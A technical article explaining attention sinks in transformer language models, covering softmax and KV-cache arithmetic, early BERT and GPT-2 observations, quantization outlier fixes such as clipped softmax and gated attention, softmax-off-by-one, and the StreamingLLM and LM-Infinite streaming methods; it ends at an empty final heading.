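# Attention sinks and their use in streaming inference and model design

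## How attention, softmax and the key-value cache work

An attention sink is a token, or a position in a text, that receives a large share of a language model's attention although it carries little relevant information. In models that generate text, the sink is usually the first token, whatever it is. The effect occurs in transformers, the family of neural networks behind nearly all current language models. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2024) named it in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They wanted a way to do streaming inference, which means running a model on input with no fixed end, such as a day-long conversation. Model developers have since begun to build sinks, or substitutes for them, into their models. Attention sinks and their uses depend on the arithmetic inside the attention layer and on what the software keeps in memory from one token to the next.

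### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses a table to look up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. In GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, each vector has 12,288 entries. The lookup ignores context, so "mole" starts with the same vector whether the sentence is about an animal, a skin blemish or a quantity of carbon dioxide. Sanderson and Sun (2024) use this example in *Attention in transformers, step-by-step* to show that attention moves information from the surrounding tokens into the vector for "mole", so that later layers can distinguish the meanings.

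The vector at each position works as a running total. Every layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treated this running total as the central object in a transformer, and it goes by the name of the residual stream. If zᵢ is the stream at position i, the attention step of a layer is

zᵢ ← zᵢ + (sum over heads of what each head computes from z₁, …, zᵢ)

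Attention heads are the parallel units that do this mixing, and they are the only parts of the model that read from other positions. The other main component of a layer, a small feed-forward network, reads only the stream at its own position, as *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes. Both components add their output to the stream, so a head that outputs a vector of zeros leaves the token's representation unchanged, while one that outputs something irrelevant disturbs the input to every later layer.

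### What one head computes

Each head has three learned matrices. Multiplying a token's vector by them gives three much shorter vectors (128 entries each in GPT-3): a query, a key and a value. To update the token at position i, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token that it can attend to, and divides by √d, where d is the length of the key. This gives one raw score per token, called the attention logit, which is high when the query and the key point in similar directions. Softmax, a function that exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, turns the logits into positive weights. The head then multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results.

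Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, wrote this for all positions at once:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Here Q, K and V are tables with one query, key or value per row. Dividing by √d keeps the logits in a sensible range. If the entries of a query and a key were independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance d, so with d = 128 it would typically be about 11 away from zero. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that dot products this large push softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish and training stalls. Dividing by √d brings the variance back to 1.

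Sanderson and Sun illustrate the step with the phrase "a fluffy blue creature". A head might learn matrices that align the query from "creature" with the keys from "fluffy" and "blue". The values from those two words would then shift the vector for "creature" towards something fluffy and blue. They stress that they made this head up, and real heads are much harder to interpret.

Each layer runs many attention heads in parallel. Vaswani and colleagues used 8 per layer, while GPT-3 has 96 in each of its 96 layers, over 9,000 in total. Another learned matrix maps each head's output back to the full width of the residual stream, where all the contributions add up. Most heads presumably have nothing useful to add for most tokens, as when a head that links adjectives to nouns processes a comma.

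The causal mask prevents each token from attending to later tokens. During training, a model predicts every next token of a passage at once, and without the mask it could copy the answer from the input. The usual implementation sets the logit of every later token to −∞ before the softmax. Since e to the power −∞ is zero, those tokens get zero weight, and the weights on the remaining tokens still add up to one. Encoder models such as BERT, which process a whole text at once instead of generating it, have no such mask.

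The causal mask lets every later token attend to the first token, which can attend only to itself. Its attention weight on itself is therefore 1 in every head, and its residual stream is the same whatever text follows.

### Why a head cannot abstain through its weights

Write xⱼ for the logit of token j. Its weight is

aⱼ = e^(xⱼ) / (e^(x₁) + e^(x₂) + … + e^(xₙ))

The exponential of any finite logit is positive, and softmax divides each exponential by the sum of them all, so the weights are positive and add up to one. The head's output is therefore a weighted average of the value vectors at the positions it can attend to, and no choice of finite logits can make all the weights zero.

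A head can't signal "no match" by giving every token a very low logit, because softmax weights always sum to one and depend only on the differences between logits. Subtracting 100 from every logit multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by e^(−100), which cancels. If no token matches and all the logits are equal, whether low or high, the head adds the plain average of all the values in view to the residual stream. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes this sum-to-one constraint as a widely discussed explanation of why sinks exist.

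A head's attention weights must add up to one, but the head can still in effect do nothing by putting most of its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. That token contributes almost nothing to the output, however much weight it receives. Researchers call this a no-op.

An example with round numbers shows the size of the effect. A head is updating a token late in a text. It has in view one first token, with logit 10 and a value vector near zero, and 1,000 other tokens, each with logit 0 and an ordinary value. Since e^10 is about 22,026 and e^0 is 1, the first token gets

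e^10 / (e^10 + 1000) = 22,026 / 23,026 ≈ 95.7%

of the weight. The other 1,000 tokens share the remaining 4.3%, or about 0.0043% each. The output of the head is then roughly 4.3% of the average of their values. If the first token had logit 0 like the rest, the output would be almost the whole average, some 23 times as large.

The same head can still respond to a relevant token. If one of the 1,000 tokens matches the query and its logit rises to 12, that token takes about 87.6% of the weight and the first token drops to 11.9%. A weaker match, with a logit of 5, would get only 0.6%. So the first token's logit acts as a threshold that a match has to exceed before it makes any real difference to the stream.

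The logit of 10 in the example would not arise by chance. Under the assumption behind the √d rule, logits have a standard deviation of 1, so training has to produce a value that large. The first token's share also depends on how many other tokens there are. With 100,000 tokens at logit 0 instead of 1,000, it would get only about 18%.

### The KV cache

A model generates text one token at a time, appending each new token to the text and running again to predict the next. At every step, each head needs the keys and values of all the earlier tokens to compute attention for the newest one. The causal mask prevents later tokens from changing those keys and values, so inference software computes them once and stores them in the KV cache. It can discard old queries because no later step uses them. According to *Stateful KV Cache Management for LLMs* (2025), caching reduces the work per new token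 from the order of t² to the order of t, where t is the number of tokens so far.

The price is memory. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives the size as

bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. Everything except the number of tokens is fixed by the design of the model, so the cache grows in a straight line with the text. The table applies the formula at two bytes per number. It covers three of Meta's Llama models and one of Alibaba's Qwen models, whose dimensions come from *Minima-KV* (2026).

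| Model | Layers with a growing cache | Key-value heads | Head dimension | Bytes per token | Cache at 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 32 | 128 | 524,288 | 17.2 GB |
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 40 | 128 | 819,200 | 26.8 GB |
| Llama-3-70B | 80 | 8 | 128 | 327,680 | 10.7 GB |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 | 4 | 256 | 65,536 | 2.1 GB |

For Llama-2-13B, the cache in that last column takes up about as much memory as the model's 13 billion weights. Memory is limited even at ordinary lengths. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023) describes a 13-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor with 40 GB of memory, where the weights occupy about 65%. That leaves at most 14 GB for everything else. At 0.82 MB per token, 14 GB holds about 17,000 tokens across all users, or about four conversations at the 4,000-token length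 for which Meta trained Llama 2.

The cache also slows generation. To produce one token, the processor has to read the entire cache, which Singh calculates takes far longer than the arithmetic. A server handling many users together can read the weights once for all of them, but it has to read a separate cache for each conversation.

The lower rows of the table show how designers have reduced the cache memory used per token. Llama-3-70B has 64 query heads but only 8 sets of keys and values, so eight query heads share each set. Qwen3.6-27B uses full attention in only 16 of its 64 layers, while the other 48 keep a fixed-size state. This makes the cache much smaller, but it still grows with every token in the full-attention layers, so an endless stream will eventually fill any memory.

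### Positions and sliding windows

A dot product between a query and a key contains no information about word order, so the model has to add it. Most current models use rotary position embedding (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021, *RoFormer*), which rotates each pair of entries in a query or key by an angle proportional to the token's position. Moving both tokens by the same amount leaves the angle between them unchanged, so position affects the logit only through the distance between the tokens. The cache normally holds keys in rotated form, according to *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026). This complicates matters when software deletes tokens from the middle of a text.

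Sliding-window attention limits the size of the cache by discarding the keys and values of older tokens. Each token attends only to a fixed number of the most recent tokens. With a window of 1,024 tokens, the cache of Llama-2-13B stays at 0.84 GB however long the text becomes. Vaswani and colleagues had already suggested in 2017 that attention could be restricted to a neighbourhood of r tokens, which cuts the number of comparisons per layer from n² to r × n for a text of n tokens. But they noted that information from distant tokens would then have to pass through about n/r layers instead of arriving in one step.

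A developer can train a model with such a window from the start, or an operator can impose one later on a model trained with attention to the full text. Xiao and colleagues examined the second case, which they called window attention. The first token of the text is then discarded before any other.

### Perplexity

Much of the evidence on whether such changes do harm comes as perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. At each position, take the probability that the model gave to the token which actually came next. Average the negative logarithms of these probabilities over the text, and raise e to that average:

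perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss that training minimises, and many papers report both. A model that always gave the right token probability 1 would have a perplexity of 1, the minimum. A model that guessed evenly among k tokens at every step would have a perplexity of k, or 32,000 if it guessed across a vocabulary of that size. *Rotary Embeddings*, from EleutherAI, a research group that builds open language models, compares small models that differ only in how they encode positions. The model with rotary embedding had a loss of 2.759 and a perplexity of 15.78, compared with 2.809 and 16.59 for a model with another encoding. EleutherAI counted that perplexity gap of less than one point as a clear improvement.

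Perplexities are comparable only on the same text, split into tokens the same way. They average over every token, and a model can predict most tokens fairly well from the last few sentences. A model that has lost a name from 50,000 tokens back may therefore show almost no change in perplexity until a prediction depends on that name.

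## 2019 to July 2023: early sightings and the first proposals to let heads abstain

Researchers saw attention sinks at least four years before Xiao and colleagues named them. In 2019, plots of the attention weights in BERT and GPT-2 showed heads that put most of their weight on tokens with almost no content. Researchers treated this mainly as a curiosity, or as a nuisance to filter out of the data. By 2023 it had become an engineering problem, because the same heads made models hard to compress.

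### BERT and the separator token

BERT's input starts with a special token, CLS, and has another, SEP, at the end of each passage. In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues ran 1,000 random Wikipedia segments through the base-sized BERT and recorded where each of its 144 heads put its attention. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of the attention went to SEP. Most segments were 128 tokens long and contained two SEP tokens, so evenly spread attention would have given SEP about 1/64. Heads in early layers favoured CLS, and heads in the last layers favoured full stops and commas.

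Clark and colleagues suggested that attention to SEP is a no-op, which a head uses when its function does not apply. In one head in layer 8, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that aren't nouns mostly attend to SEP. The head finds the right verb 86.8% of the time, against 40% for always picking the word two positions back. Clark and colleagues doubted that BERT collects information about the whole passage at SEP for other heads to read, because the SEP position would then have to attend broadly over the passage. More than 90% of its attention went to itself and the other SEP.

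To test this, they computed the gradient of BERT's training loss with respect to each attention weight, which measures how much a small change in that weight would change the model's predictions. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to SEP becomes high, the gradients for SEP become very small, so giving SEP slightly more or less attention hardly changes the predictions.

The no-op reading predicts this result. A head's output is the sum of aⱼvⱼ over all tokens, where aⱼ is the attention weight on token j and vⱼ is its value vector. The gradient for aⱼ is the dot product of vⱼ with the gradient at the head's output, so it is close to zero when vⱼ is. But the test covers only small changes to one weight at a time. Softmax weights sum to one, so any weight taken away from SEP would go to other tokens, whose value vectors may be large. The result therefore doesn't show that BERT could do without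 SEP.

Later work on BERT mostly fits the earlier findings. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey, reports that special tokens receive less attention when the measure includes the length of the vectors that the attention weights multiply. *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT* (2022) is an exception, reporting that SEP and CLS both received very little attention on program code. Code is full of brackets and other punctuation that could serve the same purpose, so this may only mean that the tokens acting as the sink depend on the input.

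### GPT-2 and the first token

Vig (2019), in *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models*, presented a tool that draws the attention patterns of all heads side by side. In the small version of GPT-2, which processes text from left to right, many heads put all their attention on the first token, "The", in the phrase "The quick, brown fox jumps over the lazy". Vig interpreted this as a null pattern, which appears when the text lacks whatever the head detects. He suggested giving the model a dedicated null position to receive such attention. This would separate null attention from real attention to the first word, though he wasn't sure it would improve performance.

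Two months later, *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) measured the effect over 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. On average, 57% of GPT-2's attention went to the first token, and in some heads the share was over 97%. The sentences averaged about 28 tokens. At that length, uniform attention would give the first token about 14%, since the causal mask leaves early tokens few others to attend to. Vig and Belinkov called this focus on the first token "null attention" and excluded it from the rest of their analysis as uninformative.

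The sinks in both BERT and GPT-2 are tokens that are reliably available to attention heads. Clark and colleagues pointed out that SEP and CLS are present in every input and that BERT's training never masks them, while full stops and commas are among the most common tokens in the data. In GPT-2, every position can attend to the first token.

### How quantization research reached the same place

Quantization means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits, which saves memory and energy. The usual scheme rounds each number x to one of 2ᵇ evenly spaced levels, where b is the number of bits:

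x̂ = s × (clip(round(x/s) + z, 0, 2ᵇ − 1) − z)

Here s is the distance between levels and z is the level that represents zero. With 8 bits there are 256 levels. The scheme works badly on transformer activations, the numbers a model computes as it runs, because a few of them are far larger than the rest. In one version of BERT, the largest are about 735. If the levels span 0 to 735, each step is 2.9 wide and everything between −1.4 and 1.4 rounds to zero. A narrower range would cut off the outliers, and earlier studies had found that this damages the model's predictions.

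In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) looked for the origin of these outliers. They fine-tuned BERT-base on a sentence-pair task and recorded every value more than six standard deviations from the mean in the output of the feed-forward networks in layers 10 and 11. The outliers occurred in only a few of the output vectors' 768 dimensions, and over 97% of them were at SEP tokens, full stops and commas.

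The dimension with the most outliers was in the part of the vector that corresponds to the third attention head. That head put almost all its attention on SEP and similar tokens, whose value vectors were small, so it added almost nothing to the residual stream. This was direct evidence about the value vectors, whereas the gradient test's evidence had been indirect. For some inputs, the head moved part of its attention to other tokens and so updated only some positions. Bondarenko and colleagues found a similar pattern in a vision transformer, a model that treats patches of an image as tokens. Its outliers occurred in uninformative patches, often in the background, which received most of the attention in the next layer. The value vectors for these patches were smaller than those for other patches, though not as close to zero as in BERT.

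They proposed a mechanism by which the no-op produces the outliers. For a head to add nothing, the sink's logit must be much higher than all the others. If 127 other tokens have logit 0, a sink logit of 9.4 leaves them 1% of the weight in total, and each further tenfold reduction in their share requires raising the sink logit by another 2.3. Layer normalization makes this margin harder to reach because it rescales each token's vector to a standard size. The feed-forward network in the previous layer therefore has to output an enormous value at the sink token, so that it still stands out after rescaling. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so some gradient always remains to widen the margin. On this account, the outliers keep growing for as long as training continues.

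### Clipped softmax and a gate on attention

If heads produce outliers because they can't reach zero, then a way to reach it should remove them. Bondarenko and colleagues tried two. Clipped softmax stretches the weights slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and cuts off whatever falls outside:

clipped_softmax(x) = clip((ζ − γ) × softmax(x) + γ, 0, 1), with ζ ≥ 1 and γ ≤ 0

With ζ = 1 and γ = −0.03, any weight below about 0.029 becomes exactly zero. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 128 tokens gives each one a weight of about 0.0078, so all of its weights become zero. The head can therefore abstain without a sink or large logits. Clipped weights also pass back no gradient, which should stop the outliers from growing.

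Varying the two parameters separately tested the proposed mechanism. Setting γ to −0.03, which permits exact zeros, reduced the largest activations in BERT from 735 to 20. Setting ζ to 1.03, which permits exact ones, did not reduce them (741). A γ of −0.003 also did little, as one would expect, because attention spread evenly over 128 tokens then stays above the cutoff. The right γ depends on the length of the text. In a smaller BERT trained on sequences of 32 to 256 tokens, γ = −α/T worked well for a length of T tokens and α between 2 and 4.

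The other proposal, gated attention, leaves softmax alone and multiplies the head's output by a learned factor:

output = sigmoid(G(x)) × softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For each head, G is a small learned function of the current token's vector, in the simplest case a weighted sum of the head's own 64 entries plus a constant. The head can therefore shut off its output at one position and leave it on at the next, whatever its attention weights are. This simplest version adds 65 parameters per head, or 9,360 across base-sized BERT. Results depend somewhat on the gates' starting values. Gates that began almost fully open gave results much like ordinary attention, including the outliers, while gates that began almost closed reduced accuracy.

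Bondarenko and colleagues trained models from scratch with each variant and then quantized their weights and activations to 8 bits. They used BERT, OPT (a family of text-generating models from Meta) and the vision transformer (ViT). The table gives perplexity (lower is better) for the language models and accuracy in per cent (higher is better) for ViT.

| Model | Attention | Before quantization | After, at 8 bits | Largest activation |
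|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | standard | 4.49 | 1,294 | 735 |
| | clipped softmax | 4.39 | 4.52 | 21.5 |
| | gated | 4.45 | 4.65 | 39.2 |
| OPT-125M | standard | 15.84 | 21.18 | 340 |
| | clipped softmax | 16.29 | 37.20 | 63.2 |
| | gated | 15.55 | 16.02 | 8.7 |
| ViT | standard | 80.75% | 69.24% | 359 |
| | clipped softmax | 80.89% | 79.77% | 73.7 |
| | gated | 81.01% | 79.82% | 79.8 |
| OPT-350M | standard | 13.19 | 37.52 | 253 |
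| | gated | 13.01 | 14.42 | 65.4 |
| OPT-1.3B | standard | 12.13 | 989.6 | 428 |
| | gated | 12.21 | 29.95 | 67.2 |

For BERT and ViT, both methods remove nearly all the damage from quantization. On OPT, however, clipped softmax made the quantized model worse than the standard one. Bondarenko and colleagues had no explanation. The causal mask may be the reason. The tenth token can attend to only ten tokens, so its average attention weight is 0.1, while the five-hundredth can attend to 500, with an average of 0.002, and a single cutoff can't suit both.

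The gate worked on every model, but less completely on the largest, OPT-1.3B. Quantization still raised the gated model's perplexity from 12.21 to 29.95, which is far better than the 989.6 without the gate but not nearly lossless, as it was for the small models. Even 1.3 billion parameters was small for a language model in 2023, and Bondarenko and colleagues expected the effect to hold at larger scale but hadn't tested it. They were also cautious about the slight gains before quantization, which did not appear under all settings.

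### Softmax-off-by-one

On 24 July 2023, a month after the Qualcomm paper, a developer of statistics software published a simpler proposal on his blog. Miller (2023), in *Attention Is Off By One*, argued that softmax suits a forced choice between alternatives, while an attention head makes an optional addition to the residual stream and should be free to pass. His remedy was to add 1 to the denominator:

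softmax₁(x)ᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / (1 + e^(x₁) + e^(x₂) + … + e^(xₙ))

The weights now add up to S/(1 + S), where S is the sum of the exponentials. If all the logits are very negative, S is close to zero and so is every weight. When S is large, the 1 hardly matters and the function behaves like ordinary softmax. The ratio between any two weights is always the same as in ordinary softmax. Since e⁰ = 1, the change is equivalent to adding an imaginary token whose logit is always 0 and whose value vector is zero.

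Miller contrasted this with ordinary softmax, whose weights he said tend to 1/k for k tokens as all the logits go to minus infinity. That is true only if the differences between the logits also go to zero. With two tokens whose logits are −100 and −110, the first still gets more than 99.99% of the weight. Ordinary softmax weights always sum to one, however, while the sum of softmax-off-by-one weights can approach zero.

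Like Qualcomm, he wanted models that fit on cheap hardware. He called the work of Bondarenko and colleagues the best analysis of the outliers, and said he was "99.44% sure" that his change would remove them. But he overstated one of their results when he wrote that 97% of outliers in large language models occur at whitespace and punctuation. Their figure was for outliers at SEP, full stops and commas in BERT, a small model. He also dismissed both of their remedies. He wrote that the gate adds "millions of new parameters", but the simple version would add about 1.2 million to GPT-3, which has 175 billion, and fewer than ten thousand to BERT.

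Miller objected to clipped softmax because clipped weights have no gradient, so a head can't learn from them. He listed a gradient that never vanishes among the advantages of his own function, softmax-off-by-one. But according to Bondarenko and colleagues, that lasting gradient is what makes outliers grow. If they are right, softmax-off-by-one could leave part of the outlier problem unsolved.

In the earlier example, a first token with logit 10 left 4.3% of the weight to 1,000 other tokens at logit 0. Softmax-off-by-one removes the need for that first token, but the head must then lower the other 1,000 logits to −10 to get the same 4.3%, so the gap is still 10. Lowering every logit at once may be easier for the head than making one token stand out, in which case the outliers would shrink, but only training can show whether that happens.

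Miller ran no experiments but invited readers to run them. As a shortcut, he suggested putting a vector of zeros before every input to a network without bias terms, so that each head has a token with a logit of 0 and a value of zero. The model would still need retraining. Xiao and colleagues soon trained a small model with his function, but it still relied on several initial tokens, according to MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*.

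### The same device in older code

The option Miller proposed had been in standard software for years, although he wrote that, as far as he had read, nobody had thought to try it. *Source code for fairseq.modules.multihead_attention*, from the mid-2019 version 0.7.0 of Facebook's toolkit for language models, has a switch named add_zero_attn. The documentation for version 1.8.1 of PyTorch, the most widely used library for neural networks, describes the same switch as adding zeros to the keys and values. A key of zeros has a dot product of 0 with every query, so it adds exactly 1 to the softmax denominator, and a value of zeros adds nothing to the output, which makes the result the same as softmax-off-by-one. Google's Mesh TensorFlow and Flaxformer libraries also offered an extra logit in the softmax. Flaxformer kept it for compatibility with older models, so presumably someone at Google had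 trained models with it.

Nor was Miller the first to object in print to weights that must add up to one. Richter and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage*, pointed out that a weighted average can never leave the region spanned by the value vectors. They replaced softmax with

aⱼ = g × (xⱼ − μ)/σ + b

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logits, and g and b are learned numbers that start at 1 and 0. Weights can then be negative. On a synthetic task of picking out one number in a list, the models with softmax learned well under a narrower range of training settings. But this is a different device from Miller's, and it gives a head no easy way to abstain. Dividing by σ stretches even tiny differences between logits to a fixed spread, so a head that finds nothing relevant still hands out weights of full size.

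Richter and Wattenhofer also noted that averaging N unrelated values shrinks the result by a factor of about √N. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens would therefore produce an output about 32 times smaller than a typical value vector, which is close to a no-op even without a sink. But a head built to react sharply to certain words would have to give all the others nearly equal logits, and in a short text the average isn't small.

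Fairseq and PyTorch had a second option, add_bias_kv, which appends a learned key and value instead of zeros. The extra entry's logit varies with the query, so the model can learn when to attend to it, and training can make its value as small as needed. This entry resembles the dedicated null position that Vig proposed in April 2019. Both options were off by default.

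## September 2023: why sliding-window caches failed, and the fix

In the summer of 2023, Guangxuan Xiao, then an intern at Meta, wanted a chatbot to handle conversations longer than its training texts. He and his colleagues tested sliding-window attention, which seemed the obvious choice because it keeps the cache at a fixed size. When they ran Llama-2-13B over a 65,000-token book with a 1,024-token cache, its perplexity was 5,158, equivalent to guessing evenly among 5,158 tokens at every step. The model began to fail as soon as the text outgrew the cache and the first token dropped out. Keeping the first four tokens in the cache alongside the latest 1,020 brought the perplexity down to 5.40.

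The table compares four ways of processing the same book, where T is the length of the text and L is the size of the cache. Xiao and colleagues called their fix StreamingLLM.

| Method | What the model can attend to | Work grows with | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense attention | all earlier tokens | T² | 5,641 |
| Window attention | the latest L tokens, from the cache | T × L | 5,158 |
| Sliding window with re-computation | the latest L tokens, processed afresh for each new token | T × L² | 5.43 |
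| StreamingLLM | the first 4 tokens and the latest L − 4 | T × L | 5.40 |

Dense attention, which keeps every earlier token in the cache, did no better than sliding-window attention. Meta trained Llama 2 on texts of about 4,000 tokens, and the model fails on longer ones.

Re-computation discards the cache at every step and reruns the model on the latest L tokens. It works without access to the start of the book, so losing that information isn't why window attention fails. Unfamiliar positions can't be the cause either, because rotary encoding depends only on the distance between two tokens, and no distance inside the window exceeds 1,024.

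### Position or meaning

Xiao and colleagues plotted the attention of Llama-2-7B, averaged over 256 short sentences. Heads in the bottom two layers attended mostly to nearby tokens, while those in the layers above attended heavily to the first token. In long texts, the first token also often received more than half of the 4,096th token's attention. Vig and Belinkov had measured a similar share in GPT-2, on sentences less than a hundredth the length of those texts.

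To test whether the first four tokens matter for their meaning or their position, Xiao and colleagues replaced them with line breaks and kept those in the cache. Perplexity was 5.60, slightly worse than the 5.40 with the original tokens but far better than the 5,158 with no opening tokens in the cache. In the slides for their conference talk, they concluded that the opening tokens matter because of their position.

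The test shows that the model does not depend on the particular words. It is weaker evidence that any token would work, because a line break is a separator, and BERT's attention heads attend strongly to separators wherever they appear. Using four ordinary words from another book would have been a stricter test.

With rotary encoding, the causal mask sets the first token apart, since no head can directly look up which token is number 0. The mask lets the first token attend only to itself, so its residual stream can take a form that later tokens don't have. This would explain why re-computation works. When the model runs afresh on the latest 1,024 tokens, the oldest has nothing before it and can become the new sink. In an ordinary window cache, the oldest surviving token keeps the key and value that the model computed when other tokens stood before it, so it can't simply take over as the sink.

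### What eviction does to a head

The arithmetic of softmax shows how much damage the loss of one token can do. In the earlier example, the first token, whose value vector was close to zero, supplied 22,026 of the 23,026 in the softmax denominator, and 1,000 other tokens supplied the rest. Once it leaves the cache, only 1,000 remains in the denominator. The share of the weight on ordinary tokens changes as follows:

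before: 1,000 / 23,026 ≈ 4.3%

after: 1,000 / 1,000 = 100%

Each ordinary token's weight rises from 0.0043% to 0.1%. These weights stay in the same proportion to each other, so the head's output points in nearly the same direction as before but is about 23 times as large. The head previously added almost nothing to the residual stream, and it now adds the full average of 1,000 irrelevant values.

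If the sink held a share a of a head's attention weight and its value vector is close to zero, evicting it multiplies the head's output by about 1/(1 − a). The factor is 2 when the sink held 50% of the weight, 10 at 90%, and 100 at 99%. Heads that put nearly all their weight on the sink, and so were close to a no-op, change the most.

Evicting the sink also removes the threshold a match had to exceed. In the same example, a weak match with logit 5 gets 0.6% of the weight with the sink and 12.9% without it, so the head starts to respond to tokens it had learned to ignore.

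Xiao and colleagues say the collapse occurs because removing the first tokens takes away a large part of the softmax denominator, which moves the attention weights far from those the model normally works with. They report no measurements of the heads' outputs before and after eviction, so the factor of 23 illustrates the mechanism and is not a finding about Llama 2. The effect occurs in heads in most layers at once, and each layer takes the disturbed output of the layers below as its input. The model then stores keys and values computed from those disturbed vectors, and later tokens attend to them.

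### How many tokens a model needs

Xiao and colleagues varied the number of initial tokens in the cache for four models, holding the total cache size at 4,096 tokens for Llama-2-7B and 2,048 for the others. They measured perplexity on 400,000 tokens from PG19, a collection of long books.

| Initial tokens kept | Falcon-7B | MPT-7B | Pythia-12B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.90 | 460.29 | 21.62 | 3,359.95 |
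| 1 | 12.12 | 14.99 | 11.95 | 11.88 |
| 2 | 12.12 | 15.00 | 12.09 | 10.51 |
| 4 | 12.12 | 14.99 | 12.09 | 9.59 |
| 8 | 12.12 | 14.98 | 12.02 | 9.54 |

"Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" concluded that keeping one or two initial tokens in the cache is not enough and that four generally are. Its results support this only for Llama-2-7B. The other three models recover fully with a single token, and Pythia-12B does marginally better with one than with four. Not all transformers need four, then, but four is a sensible default because the three extra tokens add almost no overhead.

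Xiao and colleagues' explanation for needing several sinks has the same difficulty. They suggest that these models learned to use several positions because they had no consistent first token in training, but they describe the other models as lacking one too, so those should also need several sinks. Meta did put a start marker before each paragraph for Llama 2, but it did so before cutting the text into chunks, so the first token of a chunk was usually arbitrary.

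The size of the collapse also varies between models far more than the headline figure suggests. Without any initial tokens, Falcon-7B's perplexity rises from 12.12 to 17.90, which is a serious loss of quality but not gibberish. Llama-2-7B's rises from under 10 to over 3,000. One possible reason is that Falcon and Pythia also use common tokens such as full stops as sinks, and a window of 2,048 tokens always contains some of those. This is a guess that the perplexities alone can't confirm.

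### The rolling cache, step by step

StreamingLLM divides the cache into two parts. One permanently holds the keys and values of the first four tokens, and the other is an ordinary sliding window over the most recent tokens.

Xiao's master's thesis, *Efficient Deployment Algorithms for Large Language Models* (2024), illustrates a small example with room for eight tokens, including the one the model is processing. Tokens 0 to 7 fill the space. To make room for token 8, the software deletes token 4, the oldest one that isn't a sink. For token 9, it deletes token 5. While the model processes token 9, the cache holds tokens 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8, with a gap between 3 and 6.

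The model needs a position for each of these tokens, and StreamingLLM numbers them by their place in the cache, as if the gap did not exist:

| Token in the text | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position the model uses | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Distances among the recent tokens are the same under either numbering, but the distance to the sinks changes. Token 9, for example, is now 7 places from token 0 instead of 9. By the four-millionth token, the true distance to the start is about a thousand times longer than any distance in Llama 2's training, while the distance within the cache never exceeds the cache size.

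Under this numbering, a token's position falls by one each time an older token leaves the cache, so a key rotated before it was stored would soon have the wrong angle. StreamingLLM therefore stores unrotated keys, unlike the usual cache, and rotates them at every step according to their current positions.

The MPT models use ALiBi instead of rotary encoding. ALiBi lowers each logit by an amount proportional to the distance between the two tokens, and StreamingLLM measures that distance within the cache rather than in the full text. If it used distances in the full text, the penalty on the first token would grow without limit, and the token would eventually stop working as a sink even though it was still in the cache.

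The method changes none of the model's weights and needs no further training, but it does require a relative position encoding, such as rotary encoding or ALiBi. In Llama-2-13B, the keys and values of the four sink tokens take up 3.3 MB, about 0.4% of a 1,024-token cache.

### LM-Infinite

In August, a month earlier, another team with an intern at Meta had published nearly the same remedy in *LM-Infinite* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The paper examines why language models fail on texts longer than those in their training. Xiao and colleagues cite it as concurrent work.

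Han and colleagues identified three causes. First, at distances the model has never seen, attention logits can become much larger than in training. Second, each token in a longer text has more tokens to attend to, so attention spreads more thinly unless the logits grow. Third, a sliding window hides the first tokens, which the model represents differently from later ones. When Han and colleagues plotted the output of Llama's first layer, tokens from different parts of a text occupied different regions, although the model receives no absolute positions.

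The method lets each token attend to a few dozen initial tokens and to the most recent tokens, up to the training length, and it caps every distance between tokens at that length. Keeping anywhere from 10 to 100 initial tokens worked about equally well, but quality dropped immediately when none were kept. With these changes, models from the Llama, MPT and GPT-J families stayed fluent up to 32,000 tokens, and decoding at that length was 2.72 times as fast.

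A later version of the paper tested the two parts separately on the original Llama. With the first tokens kept but no cap on distance, prediction broke down just past the training length. With the cap but no limit on the number of tokens, prediction got steadily worse. It remained stable only when both parts were used together. This means that StreamingLLM must not only keep the sink but also keep its distance within the range used in training, which it does by numbering tokens by their position in the cache.

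The two teams disagreed about why the first tokens matter. Han and colleagues argued that these tokens carry information about position, and that without them the output of attention can't reach the region where their value vectors lie. Xiao and colleagues argued that they absorb excess attention. Keeping the first tokens should help under either account, so the success of the fix doesn't show which is right. The value vectors are a better test, because they should be close to zero if the tokens are only sinks but not if they supply information. Bondarenko and colleagues had found small values at the sinks in BERT, which favours Xiao and colleagues' account, though BERT has no causal mask and its sinks aren't first tokens.

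### Four million tokens

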